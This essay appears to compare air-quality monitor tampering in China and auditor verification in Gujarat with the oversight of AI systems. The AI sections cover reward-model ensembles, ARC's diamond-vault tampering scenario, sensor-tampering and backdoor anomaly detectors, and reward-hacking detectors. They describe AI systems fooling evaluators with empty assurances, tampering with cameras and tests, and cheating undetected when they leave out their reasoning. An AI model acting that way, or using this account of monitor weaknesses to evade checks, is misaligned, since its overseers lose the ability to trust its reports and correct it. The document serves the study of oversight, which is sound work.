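The remedy in the 2017 paper is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. This is an early form of decoupled feedback, though the feedback concerns another state instead of another action. For example, a person might occasionally give the agent a careful evaluation of some other situation, or the agent might learn from stories which outcomes people value.

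A case with two states shows the difference. Each state's true reward is either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might see a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1 if neither state is corrupt, 0 and 0 if the second is, or 1 and 1 if the first is. If the agent can instead see both rewards from either state, and it sees 0 and 1 each time, the true rewards must be 0 and 1. Any other pair would require both states to be corrupt.

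Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that state from at least one place that the designers know to be safe, or from more than 2q places of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case, at least q + 1 places give the true reward, so the agent can identify it by majority. An agent that meets one of these conditions for every state, and aims for the true reward, has an average regret per step that shrinks towards zero.

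Detecting an error takes fewer measurements than correcting it. If at most q readings are false and the rest are exact, then q + 1 readings include at least one accurate one, which will disagree with any false one. Correcting the error takes 2q + 1 readings. With q = 2, detection takes three readings and correction takes five. Suppose the true PM10 level is 150 and someone has blocked two monitors so that each reads 60. With three monitors, the regulator sees 60, 60 and 150 and knows that something is wrong, but would be mistaken to side with the majority. With four monitors, there is a tie. With five, the regulator sees 150 three times and can trust it.

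Real monitors never agree exactly, but if at most q of 2q + 1 readings are false, the median can't fall outside the range of the accurate readings. For example, if two monitors falsely read 60 and three accurate ones read 140, 150 and 155, the median is 140, while the average is 113. The regulator has to tolerate some disagreement, though, so an official who lowers a reading by less than the tolerated amount will go unnoticed.

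The theorem also assumes that an observation is corrupt because of where the observer is, not because of what it is observing. That fits a faulty sensor, but not a city that cleans the air around all five of its monitors, so that their readings agree and are all too low. And the regulator has to know q. If it allows for two blocked monitors out of five and officials have blocked three, the majority is wrong, and the regulator can't tell from the readings.

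### When monitors fail together

The case for adding monitors usually rests on multiplying probabilities. If each of three monitors independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the probability that all three are corrupt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance that some shared cause corrupts every monitor at once, that probability rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

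| Monitors | All corrupt, if independent | All corrupt, with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

The second monitor is still well worth having, but monitors beyond the third barely help, because the probability can't fall below 2%. The money would be better spent on making the shared cause less likely.

Shared causes of error are common in pollution monitoring. When one company maintains all of a city's stations and the city gives that company another contract, as in the cases Fisman and colleagues studied, every station could be inaccurate for the same reason. In Xi'an, by contrast, comparison with neighbouring stations revealed Li Sen's tampering because nobody had put cotton in those stations during the same hours.

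Deliberate tampering also makes monitor failures less independent than equipment faults are, since an official willing to block one sampler is probably willing to block three. Extra monitors then help mainly because tampering takes more work and more people have to keep quiet. They help most when they differ in ways that matter to the agent, such as who runs them, where they are and how they measure.

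### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how a second measurement changes people's behavior comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. An outside firm visits three times a year, samples the plant's air emissions and waste water, and reports the results to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the firm.

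In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. For two years, these plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the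 colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

One audit team may cover at most 15 plants a year. If a team invented its readings for all 15, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance of at least one repeat visit would be 96%.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants that were still under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. This allowed a direct comparison of reported and actual pollution. For particles from boiler chimneys, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit:

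| System | Auditors' readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | Colleges' readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. The difference doesn't seem to come from better auditors joining the new system, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where they faced checks.

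A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the new system also emitted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. The colleges' readings did not expose individual plants to punishment, since after the first year the regulator received only a summary of the auditors' accuracy. Plants presumably cut emissions because the auditors' reports had become believable.

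The study can't show how much of this was due to the repeat visits, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and the visits alone would be a weak deterrent. The reform also didn't end false reporting, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

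An AI developer could copy the design fairly directly. If a fast model scores every answer, a slower and more reliable process could rescore a random 20% of them. The developer could then use the differences to correct the fast model. This would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because the developer can choose the scoring model and doesn't have to arrange independent payment for it.

### The monitor at the embassy

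The US Embassy in Beijing and American consulates ran monitors that local officials had no access to, so outsiders could check Chinese readings against them. Early comparisons suggested that tampering had ended with the reforms that began in 2012. Stoerk found signs of manipulation in Beijing's figures up to 2012 and none in 2013. Liang and colleagues found that official stations in five cities did not report lower PM2.5 than the American monitors between 2013 and 2015.

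Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, disagreed. They compared hourly readings from embassies and government stations in five cities from January 2015 to June 2017. A difference between the two is weak evidence of misreporting, because embassies tend to be in city centres, where the air is usually a bit dirtier. So they estimated the normal relationship between the embassy's reading and the average of nearby government stations, and looked for individual hours that departed from it. With the cut-off they chose, chance would produce about 1,012 such hours out of 101,245. They found 1,390, and in 68% of them the government figure was too low. Four of the cities had more of these hours than expected, while Shanghai had slightly fewer.

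The method passed two tests. In Taiwan, where the researchers had no reason to suspect tampering, five pairs of neighbouring stations showed no excess of breaks. The second test used the Chinese cities of Xinyu and Xinyang, where officials had tampered with one station per city in September and October 2017. Comparing that station with the others in its city gave 106 breaks in Xinyu and 93 in Xinyang, when about 71 and 57 would be expected by chance. Some earlier periods also had too many breaks, so the tampering may have started before the ministry noticed it. There was no excess in the seven two-month periods after October 2017.

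Even so, the result for the five cities is weaker than it looks. The excess is 378 hours, or fewer than four in every thousand. Breaks were more likely when the embassy reported heavy pollution, which Turiel and Kaufmann treat as a sign of deliberate tampering, but some of that pattern would appear without tampering. If smoke from a nearby fire drifts past the embassy, its monitor reads high and the government average doesn't, so the hour counts as both heavily polluted and a break. The Taiwanese test compared one station with one other, so it can't rule this out. Shanghai's embassy-style comparison worked the same way and produced no excess, which is some evidence against this explanation.

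The method would also miss an official who lowered every reading by the same proportion, because the reduction would be part of the normal relationship between the two sets of readings. And a disagreement between two sources doesn't by itself show which one is wrong, so the study has to assume that the American readings are accurate. This assumption makes the embassy the safe observer in the 2017 theorem.

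AP's *Scientists around the globe raise concerns* reported that in March 2025 the US government stopped sharing air-quality readings from its embassies and consulates, citing funding. According to Eos (2025), the closure of the programme's web page removed about 17 years of data from some 80 diplomatic posts, although some experts said the monitors were still running. Rebecca L. Root writes that scientists in Thailand had used the high-quality monitor at the US embassy in Bangkok to calibrate cheaper sensors across the region. Losing one trusted monitor can therefore make many others less reliable.

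### Who may take the second measurement

In parts of the United States, the dispute is over whether a regulator may use a second measurement taken by someone else. Business Report's *Louisiana restricts the use of community air data as federal monitoring declines* reports that the number of government monitors has fallen by nearly half and that nearly six in ten counties have no public monitor. Many of the remaining monitors are far from major polluters or can't detect the toxic chemicals that nearby plants release. Some communities near refineries and chemical plants have bought low-cost sensors instead, in some cases with EPA money.

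In 2024 Louisiana became the first state to restrict the use of air data that communities collect themselves. The Environmental Law Institute's *Louisiana's Law Targets Community Air Monitoring* reports that under this law, groups that collect data to allege a violation must use federally approved methods. *Chemical industry backed laws in three US states* (Alexander and Racino, 2026) reports that Kentucky and Ohio have passed very similar laws, which bar regulators from acting on community-collected air data.

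An investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight found that an association of chemical companies had helped draft the Louisiana law. The association's president defended the law, saying that data used for enforcement should meet the EPA's minimum standards and that residents could still monitor the air for their own information. Floodlight reports that approved equipment costs tens of thousands of dollars, while Truthout cites a state study that estimated more than $791,000 for each regulatory-grade monitor, plus up to $200,000 a year for maintenance.

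The association has a point about enforcement. A sensor that reads 20% too high would make some compliant plants appear to exceed their limits, and a hundred sensors of the same make might all share the error. But a regulator needs much less accuracy to notice a problem than to issue a fine. A cheap sensor could show regulators where to send an approved monitor, unless a law stops them from acting on community data. Community groups sued over the Louisiana law in federal court in 2025, arguing that it violates their constitutional rights, according to Michigan Public's *Community groups say Louisiana is trying to stop them* (2025).

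### Panels of AI judges

AI developers often get a second measurement by using more models. A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging them. If one model overrates confident answers and another overrates long ones, an answer that exploits either weakness will gain less from the average than from the model with that weakness.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this with a proof that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, because the closer the average is to the true reward, the more of the apparent improvement is real. This depends on the models' errors being different enough to cancel.

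Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out what happens when they aren't. Suppose that J judges each make errors with variance σ² (a measure of their typical size), and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. Then

variance of the average's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.5, one judge has an error variance of 1, four judges have 0.625, and a hundred have 0.505. Adding judges can't reduce the variance below 0.5, the part that comes from the error they all share. A shared cause creates the same kind of floor for air monitors. A panel of J judges does as well as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is 1.6 for a panel of four.

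*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the shared error in practice. Nine language models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected for a panel with independent errors.

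The questions were chosen because people disagree about them, so some of the "shared errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Kohli controlled for difficulty by comparing questions with similar levels of human disagreement, but difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall on the main set of questions. On two further sets, the best single model beat the panel. Better ways of combining the nine votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. The problem also seems to be general, since Kohli cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

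Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal the errors the judges share. If every judge gives long answers 10 points too many, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers really were 10 points better. This is the mirror-world argument from 2017 in another setting. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors that averaging already reduces, so a panel that agrees may be accurate or may be making the same mistake. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as the result of a program that checks the answer.

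In their experiments, ensembles helped modestly. A very small model wrote 32 attempts at each of 120 school math problems, and five judges scored them. The attempt with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than with a typical single judge. But at least one of the 32 attempts was correct for about 37% of the problems. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The test was hard for the judges because so few attempts were correct.

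That experiment only chose among finished answers. Training against a panel is a harder test, because the model can learn over many steps which answers all the judges score highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward depended on the probability that an evaluator model would output "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its answers with empty assurances, such as that "the only logical conclusion" was that its answer was correct.

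The researchers then replaced the single evaluator with four models and averaged their judgements. This made the reward steadier, but the same collapse followed because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. One of the four was the model being trained, which may have made the panel easier to fool, but training did not change the other three.

Giving the evaluator the correct answer to a small share of the questions did help. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the evaluations used a known answer, and fell only slightly when 1% did. This resembles the reform in Gujarat, where checking a fifth of the readings improved the rest. It also fits the theory, because persuasive writing can't change a known answer. However, the result comes from one small model on problems with a single numerical answer, and many of the tasks for which developers want AI judges have no such answer.

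### The diamond and the cameras

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses an imaginary vault to explain a more difficult version of the problem. An AI system controls the vault and has to protect a diamond inside it, while a person watches through a camera and decides whether the diamond is safe. The system makes plans and predicts what the camera will show, and a plan scores well if the person would be satisfied. A plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera gets full marks. The system may well know that the diamond is gone, since it planned the theft or foresaw it, but reporting this would not improve its score. ARC calls the problem of getting such a system to reveal what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

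Several people have proposed adding a held-out sensor, such as a second camera or a microphone. If the first camera shows a diamond and the second shows an empty stand, somebody has tampered with the first.

The argument for an independent second camera is that a system that plans only to satisfy the first gains nothing by fooling the second. If fooling the second takes any effort that could have gone into fooling the first more reliably, the system will leave the second alone. Officials, like the thief in the vault, are different. They expect punishment if the readings disagree, so if they know about an independent monitor, they have a reason to tamper with both.

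A plan could also fool both cameras by accident. A screen near the diamond blocks every camera's view, and a convincing glass copy would fool them all. This becomes more likely as the number of scored cameras grows, because making one good fake becomes easier than tampering with each camera. A held-out sensor should therefore work differently from the scored ones. For example, a scale under the stand would detect that a picture had replaced the diamond, but it might not detect a copy of the right weight.

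Paul Christiano, who founded the centre, answered these proposals in ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. His main worry about held-out sensors is that a capable system may work out that they exist. It might notice them, or infer where they probably are from what it knows of the developers' past actions. Predicting what all the sensors will show may then be hardly any harder than predicting one. If training has taught the system to produce whatever would convince a person, it will account for the extra readings too.

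Supporters of the idea reply that developers control the system's training data. If all of that data predates the new sensor and leaves out what the developers were doing, the system is unlikely to have learned to fool that sensor. But a system that knows a lot about people will also know that they can build microphones, and removing that knowledge without damaging the system's other abilities seems hard. Christiano claims only that such failures are possible, and the supporters' reply may be good enough for less capable systems.

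Another proposal avoids settling on any particular sensor. The developer places sensors at random, records their readings, and trains a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of it. A person could then ask about hundreds of sensors that nobody has built. ARC points out that the model would have been trained only on real sensors. If its other information showed that a sensor wasn't there, it might treat a question about that sensor as evidence that something strange had happened to the data, and answer accordingly. Supporters suggest training on constructed examples in which the data includes readings from a sensor that is no longer present. But the model may then learn to predict how the developers construct examples instead of what a sensor would have shown.

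Some tampering might defeat every sensor. The system could fill the vault with tiny machines that imitate whatever any instrument would detect or, more realistically, search for sensors and tamper with each one it finds. The overseer could run an experiment, such as building an X-ray machine to look at the stand, but this fails if the system has also tampered with the equipment that records the result. If a second AI system designs the experiment, it might produce alarming evidence through its own tampering, and the overseer could then learn nothing from that evidence about the vault's earlier state.

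Assuming that real tampering takes fewer steps to expose than staged tampering can fail to tell the two apart. In an example from ARC, it takes N steps to undo and expose 10N + 100 steps of tampering. A simple attempt that took 200 steps takes only 10 to expose, while staging one in an honest vault takes 200, so the real attempt stands out. But tampering that took 5,100 steps would take 500 to expose, so the thoroughly corrupted vault would look safer than an untouched one.

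A held-out sensor also loses value each time a developer acts on its result. Suppose a training method is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound method produces an honest system 90% of the time, a system that fools only the scored camera 9% of the time, and one that fools both the scored and held-out cameras 1% of the time. For an unsound method, these figures are 1%, 90% and 9%. If the first system passes the held-out camera's check, the chance that it is fooling both cameras is about 10%. Now suppose the first three systems fail, the developer retrains by the same method each time, and the fourth passes. After three failures, the method is almost certainly unsound, so the chance that the fourth system is fooling both cameras is about 89%.

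Switching to a different method after a failure avoids much of this, because the old failures are less informative about the new method. Making small adjustments until the alarm stops is dangerous because it selects for systems that the held-out sensor can't catch. Some of the proposal's supporters would keep several held-out sensors and check each one only after a system had passed the previous one. Its more cautious critics would treat any alarm as a reason to stop and rethink the whole design.

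## When detecting tampering is easier than preventing it

A held-out sensor lets the overseer detect tampering afterwards, as a surprise inspection or a statistical test of old data does, but doesn't prevent it. Detection can be much easier than prevention because it may need to succeed only once, while prevention has to stop every attempt. Whether detection is enough depends on how often the agent tampers, what evidence survives, and how much harm the false readings do before they are discovered.

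### Twenty-eight chances to get caught

If an overseer has a 5% chance of discovering each act of tampering, independently of the others, an official who tampers once will probably get away with it. But the overseer has about a 76% chance (1 − 0.95²⁸) of discovering at least one of 28 acts, the number Caixin reported in Xi'an, and more than a 95% chance with 59 acts. Even a weak check can therefore catch an official who tampers repeatedly, and officials have reason to do so with air monitors because a city needs a good reading every day.

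The result changes if a shared feature makes all the acts easier or harder to detect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the check can't detect the official's method, and otherwise each act has a 10% chance of discovery. The average for a single act is still 5%, but the chance of discovering at least one act in 28 falls to 47%, and it can never exceed 50% however many times the official tampers. Adding a different kind of check would then help more than repeating the old one.

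Tampering is also easier to detect when the evidence lasts. Li Sen's subordinates could delete surveillance footage, but not the readings, which were already in Beijing. An overseer can test a surviving record years later, with a method that nobody had thought of when the official falsified it, and needs to find only one test that the record fails. Similarly, a developer who keeps complete logs of an AI agent's work can run each new detector over the old logs.

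Late discovery is good enough only if somebody can undo the harm. A developer who finds that a model has learned to edit its tests can restore a copy saved before training went wrong, fix the reward and retrain, which takes some extra computing time. A ministry can take back a bonus, but it can't undo the harm to residents who went running on a smoggy day because the official reading was low. If a check has a 5% chance of catching each act of tampering, the first discovery comes at the 20th act on average, so the check suits only tampering that the overseer can tolerate 20 times.

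### When there is nothing left to compare

An agent that can erase the evidence or controls every measurement is far harder to catch. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved a version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for language models that learn from an automatic checker, such as a program that compares answers with a known solution. The reasoning resembles Everitt and colleagues' 2017 proof about corrupt rewards. The checker gives the same verdicts whether or not some of the answers it accepts are wrong, so training produces the same record in both cases, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A monitor that uses only this record can't detect whether the checker accepted wrong answers.

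In one experiment, a small model had to rewrite strings of digits by given rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a planted hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, though only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then checked whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were actually correct during training, and used the results to steer the model away from wrong ones. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% from auditing every accepted answer.

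### Why rare tampering defeats a good detector

Rarity causes trouble even when the evidence survives and the detector is accurate. Take 10,000 readings, of which 1% are false, and a detector that catches 90% of the false ones but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest readings | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

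The detector raises 585 alarms, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are correct. Genuine readings are so much more common than false ones that even a small error rate on them produces most of the alarms. If 20% of the readings were false, 82% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be useful. An inspector who checked readings at random would find one false reading in every 100, while one who checked only flagged readings would find one in every six or seven. A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the 585 flagged readings, would leave 81 false readings and about 25 genuine ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be right. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, so the second test would not help with an unusual dust storm that sets off both.

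### Readings that stop just short of a limit

China's old self-reported air pollution data was well suited to detecting tampering. Cities reported figures every day for years, a city that falsified them probably did so many times, and the records survived. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) used confidential government records from 113 cities, covering 2001 to 2010, to look for signs of manipulation.

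The government converted pollution into an index and counted a day as a "blue-sky day" if the index was 100 or lower. From 2006 to 2010, a city could earn up to 20 points in an annual assessment for its share of blue-sky days, with no points below 30% and full marks above 85%. Between those limits, each extra blue-sky day added about 0.1 points, no matter how far below 100 the index was. Days just over 100 were therefore the most tempting to falsify. They were also the safest to falsify, because nobody can tell an index of 99 from 101 by eye.

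If officials report days slightly over the pollution limit as passes, the distribution of reported pollution drops sharply at the limit. For example, suppose a city has 100 days slightly below the limit and 100 slightly above it, and officials report 40 of the dirtier days as passes. The city's records would then have 140 days just below the limit and 60 just above it. A test that the economist Justin McCrary devised in 2008 estimates the height of the distribution on each side of the limit, then subtracts the logarithm of the height below from the logarithm of the height above. Here the result is ln 60 − ln 140, or about −0.85. If the city reported honestly, the result should be near 0.

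Honest cities can also have many days below the limit, because some officials close factories temporarily to save a blue-sky day, which does lower pollution. But they can't control the wind, so a city that aims for 95 will sometimes get 90 and sometimes 105. Temporary cleaning therefore produces a cluster of readings near the limit, but not a sudden drop in their number exactly at it.

Earlier researchers had applied the test to the published index, which can mislead because the index formula changes slope at certain values. For sulphur dioxide, the formula makes the distribution three times as high just above 100 as just below it, even when no one has tampered with the readings. Ghanem and Zhang tested the underlying concentrations instead. For PM10, they found a significant cliff in 61 of 111 cities, when chance alone would produce five or six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among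 the 61, but Shanghai wasn't. They found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom kept a city from having a blue-sky day.

The test shows how confident one can be that a cliff exists, but not how much a city falsified. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*, estimated that amount for each city and year. They put the manipulated share of Beijing's reported blue-sky days at between 4% and 16.8% a year, or 10 to 42 of every 250.

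A city that subtracted the same amount from every reading would leave no cliff, because the whole distribution would shift. Ghanem and Zhang called this a minor caveat. Later evidence suggests it was a larger one, since reported PM10 rose by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre when stations went automatic, which is too much to explain by lowering the readings on a few days just over the line. The cliff also exists only because the reward jumps at a threshold. If the points had depended smoothly on average pollution, officials would have had no reason to falsify particular days, and there would have been no threshold to test.

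Ghanem and Zhang also studied when cities falsified their data. They paired cities in the same province with similar geography and compared the index that each reported on days with the same visibility and weather. The visibility figures came from weather stations, whose staff had no stake in the pollution data. The suspicious differences tended to appear on clear days with little wind. Pollution doesn't disperse without wind, and a clear sky makes a low figure believable. Officials therefore seem to have chosen the days when they were least likely to be discovered, which undermines the assumption of a constant 5% chance of discovery. The comparison also can't establish which city in a pair gave the false figure.

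### Real and fake positives

AI researchers can likewise look for patterns that honest work would not produce. Roger and colleagues published the founding benchmark for this in 2023. They trained a language model to read descriptions of a series of actions and predict what several yes-or-no measurements would show afterwards. They then tried to turn this predictor into a tampering detector. They hoped that the model would have to work out what really happened to predict the readings accurately, even the faked ones, and that its internal activity would therefore contain this information.

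The training data comes in two parts. The trusted set contains examples simple enough for people to understand, and their measurements are always right. The untrusted set contains harder examples, some with tampered measurements, and the detector's designers don't know which. An example is a real positive if every measurement is positive and the desired outcome occurred, and a fake positive if every measurement is positive but the outcome didn't occur. The detector has to tell real positives from fake ones. A developer might end up with such data by first training a system to imitate people, whose actions are easy to follow, and then training it for reward, after which its actions may be too strange for people to judge.

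The diamond dataset turns ARC's imaginary vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. Code labelled "protector" and code labelled "robber" then act on the vault, and the program measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in it, and whether "Diamond" appears when it prints the contents. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault's code so that the shine and the printout always match a diamond's. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements are still positive. Each of eight versions of the dataset has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

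Roger and colleagues scored each technique by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Two simple baselines were to train a model only on the trusted examples, or to train it to predict the measurements and hope that it would be less confident about the fakes. The more elaborate techniques mostly use a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input:

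| Technique | How it works |
|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Train a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, then apply it where they all agree |
| Dirtiness probing | Train a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real ones |
| Probing after concept erasure | Remove the information about whether all measurements are positive, then train a probe on the trusted set |
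| Exclusion fine-tuning | Train the model's overall verdict on everything except untrusted examples with all measurements positive |

On the diamond programs, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89, and all four techniques beat the baselines. The ceiling is a probe trained on the true answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have. The paper is inconsistent about how close the techniques came to this ceiling. According to its discussion of the diamond results, none came near it, but according to its summary of the datasets, four came close.

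A detector also needs a cut-off score, which is hard to choose without any known fakes. Roger and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores, one for each kind of positive, and aimed to miss 5% of the fakes. The two best probes missed 3.8% and 3.5%. Both kept working across a range of proportions of fake and real positives, so the rarity of fakes mattered less than one might expect.

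The results on the other three datasets were worse. One consists of stories in which an AI system has to reach a profit target and may deceive the auditor instead. Probing for evidence did best on it but fell far short of the nearly perfect ceiling, and some baselines ranked fake successes above real ones. On a dataset about properties of edited text, the same probe beat the baselines but did not come close to the ceiling. The last dataset required the detector to decide whether a function that passes its tests is correct, and no technique beat the baselines. This dataset is the closest to the problem developers have now, although showing the tests to the model made it artificial.

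### Why tampering might leave a trace

Roger and colleagues argue that tampering should be easier to detect than most things an AI system might know and not report, partly because failed attempts leave evidence. If somebody hacks only one of two cameras, the footage no longer matches, whereas an honest plan that goes wrong produces consistently bad readings. Li Sen's cotton left evidence of this kind, since the Chang'an station's readings fell while those of neighbouring stations rose. Probing for evidence of tampering tries to learn from failed attempts what a successful one looks like inside the AI system.

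They also argue that when the diamond is in the vault, the shine, hardness and printout all look right because of one object, but when it is gone, they look right because somebody faked each of them. A model that predicts all three readings may do so through one shared step for real positives and through separate steps for fakes, and exclusion fine-tuning is meant to keep only the shared step. The method may have succeeded on the diamond programs for another reason, however, since a simpler version that lacks part of the supposed mechanism scored 0.90.

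This would also explain the failures. A program that is wrong but doesn't tamper with the tests often passes some and fails others, and with the edited texts, measurements can disagree by chance. So in both datasets, a probe trained on disagreement learns about something other than tampering.

The researchers call their view "quite speculative" and list cases it doesn't cover. Some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail. An outsider might also attack the cameras while the AI system defends them, which would look much like a system attacking its own cameras. More importantly, their datasets are fixed, so no system was trained to avoid the detector. A developer who used the detector's verdicts in training would in effect be training the system to do that.

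In principle, this kind of detection can help even when harm is irreversible. The techniques need only the model's predictions of the measurements, not the real measurements, so a developer could screen a plan before carrying it out. But the screen fails if the predictions are wrong, or the detector misses the tampering, in the rare cases that matter. That could happen if the predictor and the system making the plan were colluding.

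### Normal reasons and unusual ones

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* turns the idea about reasons into a general method. A developer collects cases in which the diamond did stay in the vault and explains, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, why it predicts a diamond on camera. For each new case, the developer checks whether the same explanation applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the picture doesn't come from a single stable object reflecting light. ARC hadn't yet worked out what counts as an explanation, and considered finding one for a large model very difficult.

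ARC proposed backdoors as a test case. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody trains a model to show only when the input contains a certain trigger. The researcher knows exactly when the unusual mechanism is active, so they can easily check whether a detector works.

In a related test, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer properly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, and by a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with normal names, and were tested on hard questions with new names of both kinds. Some detectors could also study the unlabelled test questions beforehand, and one of these averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other. Arithmetic was generally easier than other subjects, where many scores on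 the second model were close to chance, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. An earlier version of the test used only one name of each kind and gave better scores on most tasks, probably because the detectors were detecting the name rather than the faulty reasoning.

Johnston and colleagues also distinguished two situations. In one, the detector's designers can study unlabelled examples from the new setting, as a developer can if the odd behaviour recurs and does little harm. In the other, they can't study such examples beforehand because they need to catch the behaviour the first time it occurs. Detectors did modestly better in the first situation, and the researchers thought they might be useful where the stakes are low, but not yet where the stakes are high.

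*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) got better results with a different method. The method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how the model's error on each example changes. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, their errors should rise and fall together, so an example whose error doesn't move with that of any trusted example is suspicious. On language models with several types of backdoor, the method scored 0.98 or more, even when the backdoor's makers had disguised the model's internal activity to fool other detectors.

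Keenan and colleagues suggest that this happens because a backdoor must not spoil the model's normal performance, so it tends to use parameters that barely affect that performance. It is less clear whether tampering relies on such separate parameters. A coding agent uses the same skills to rewrite a test as to repair a program, so the error on tampering examples might well rise and fall with the error on honest ones.

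### Cheaper detectors

A developer may have millions of runs to check, and asking a leading model to read each one is expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector on a laptop for 15 hours, using records of agents that cheated on computer tasks and agents that didn't. It scored 0.947 and caught 83% of the cheating while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs. A much larger model acting as judge scored 0.951 and caught 71% at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers roughly estimate that the small detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run.

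Those figures are close to the ones in the worked example, so this detector has the same limitation when cheating is rare. If 1% of runs involved cheating, about 14% of its alarms would be right. Roughly a third of the runs in the test data involved cheating, because the agents had instructions to cheat. The benchmark's makers removed those instructions from the records afterwards.

The detector also depends heavily on what the agents write about their work. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning and left only their commands and the computer's output, the score fell to 0.62 and the detector caught under 9% of the cheating. A new detector trained without the reasoning scored 0.76 but still caught only 23%. Relying on the reasoning is fine while agents openly explain their shortcuts, as many did in Thaman's study, but an agent that cheated without mentioning it would usually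 go undetected.

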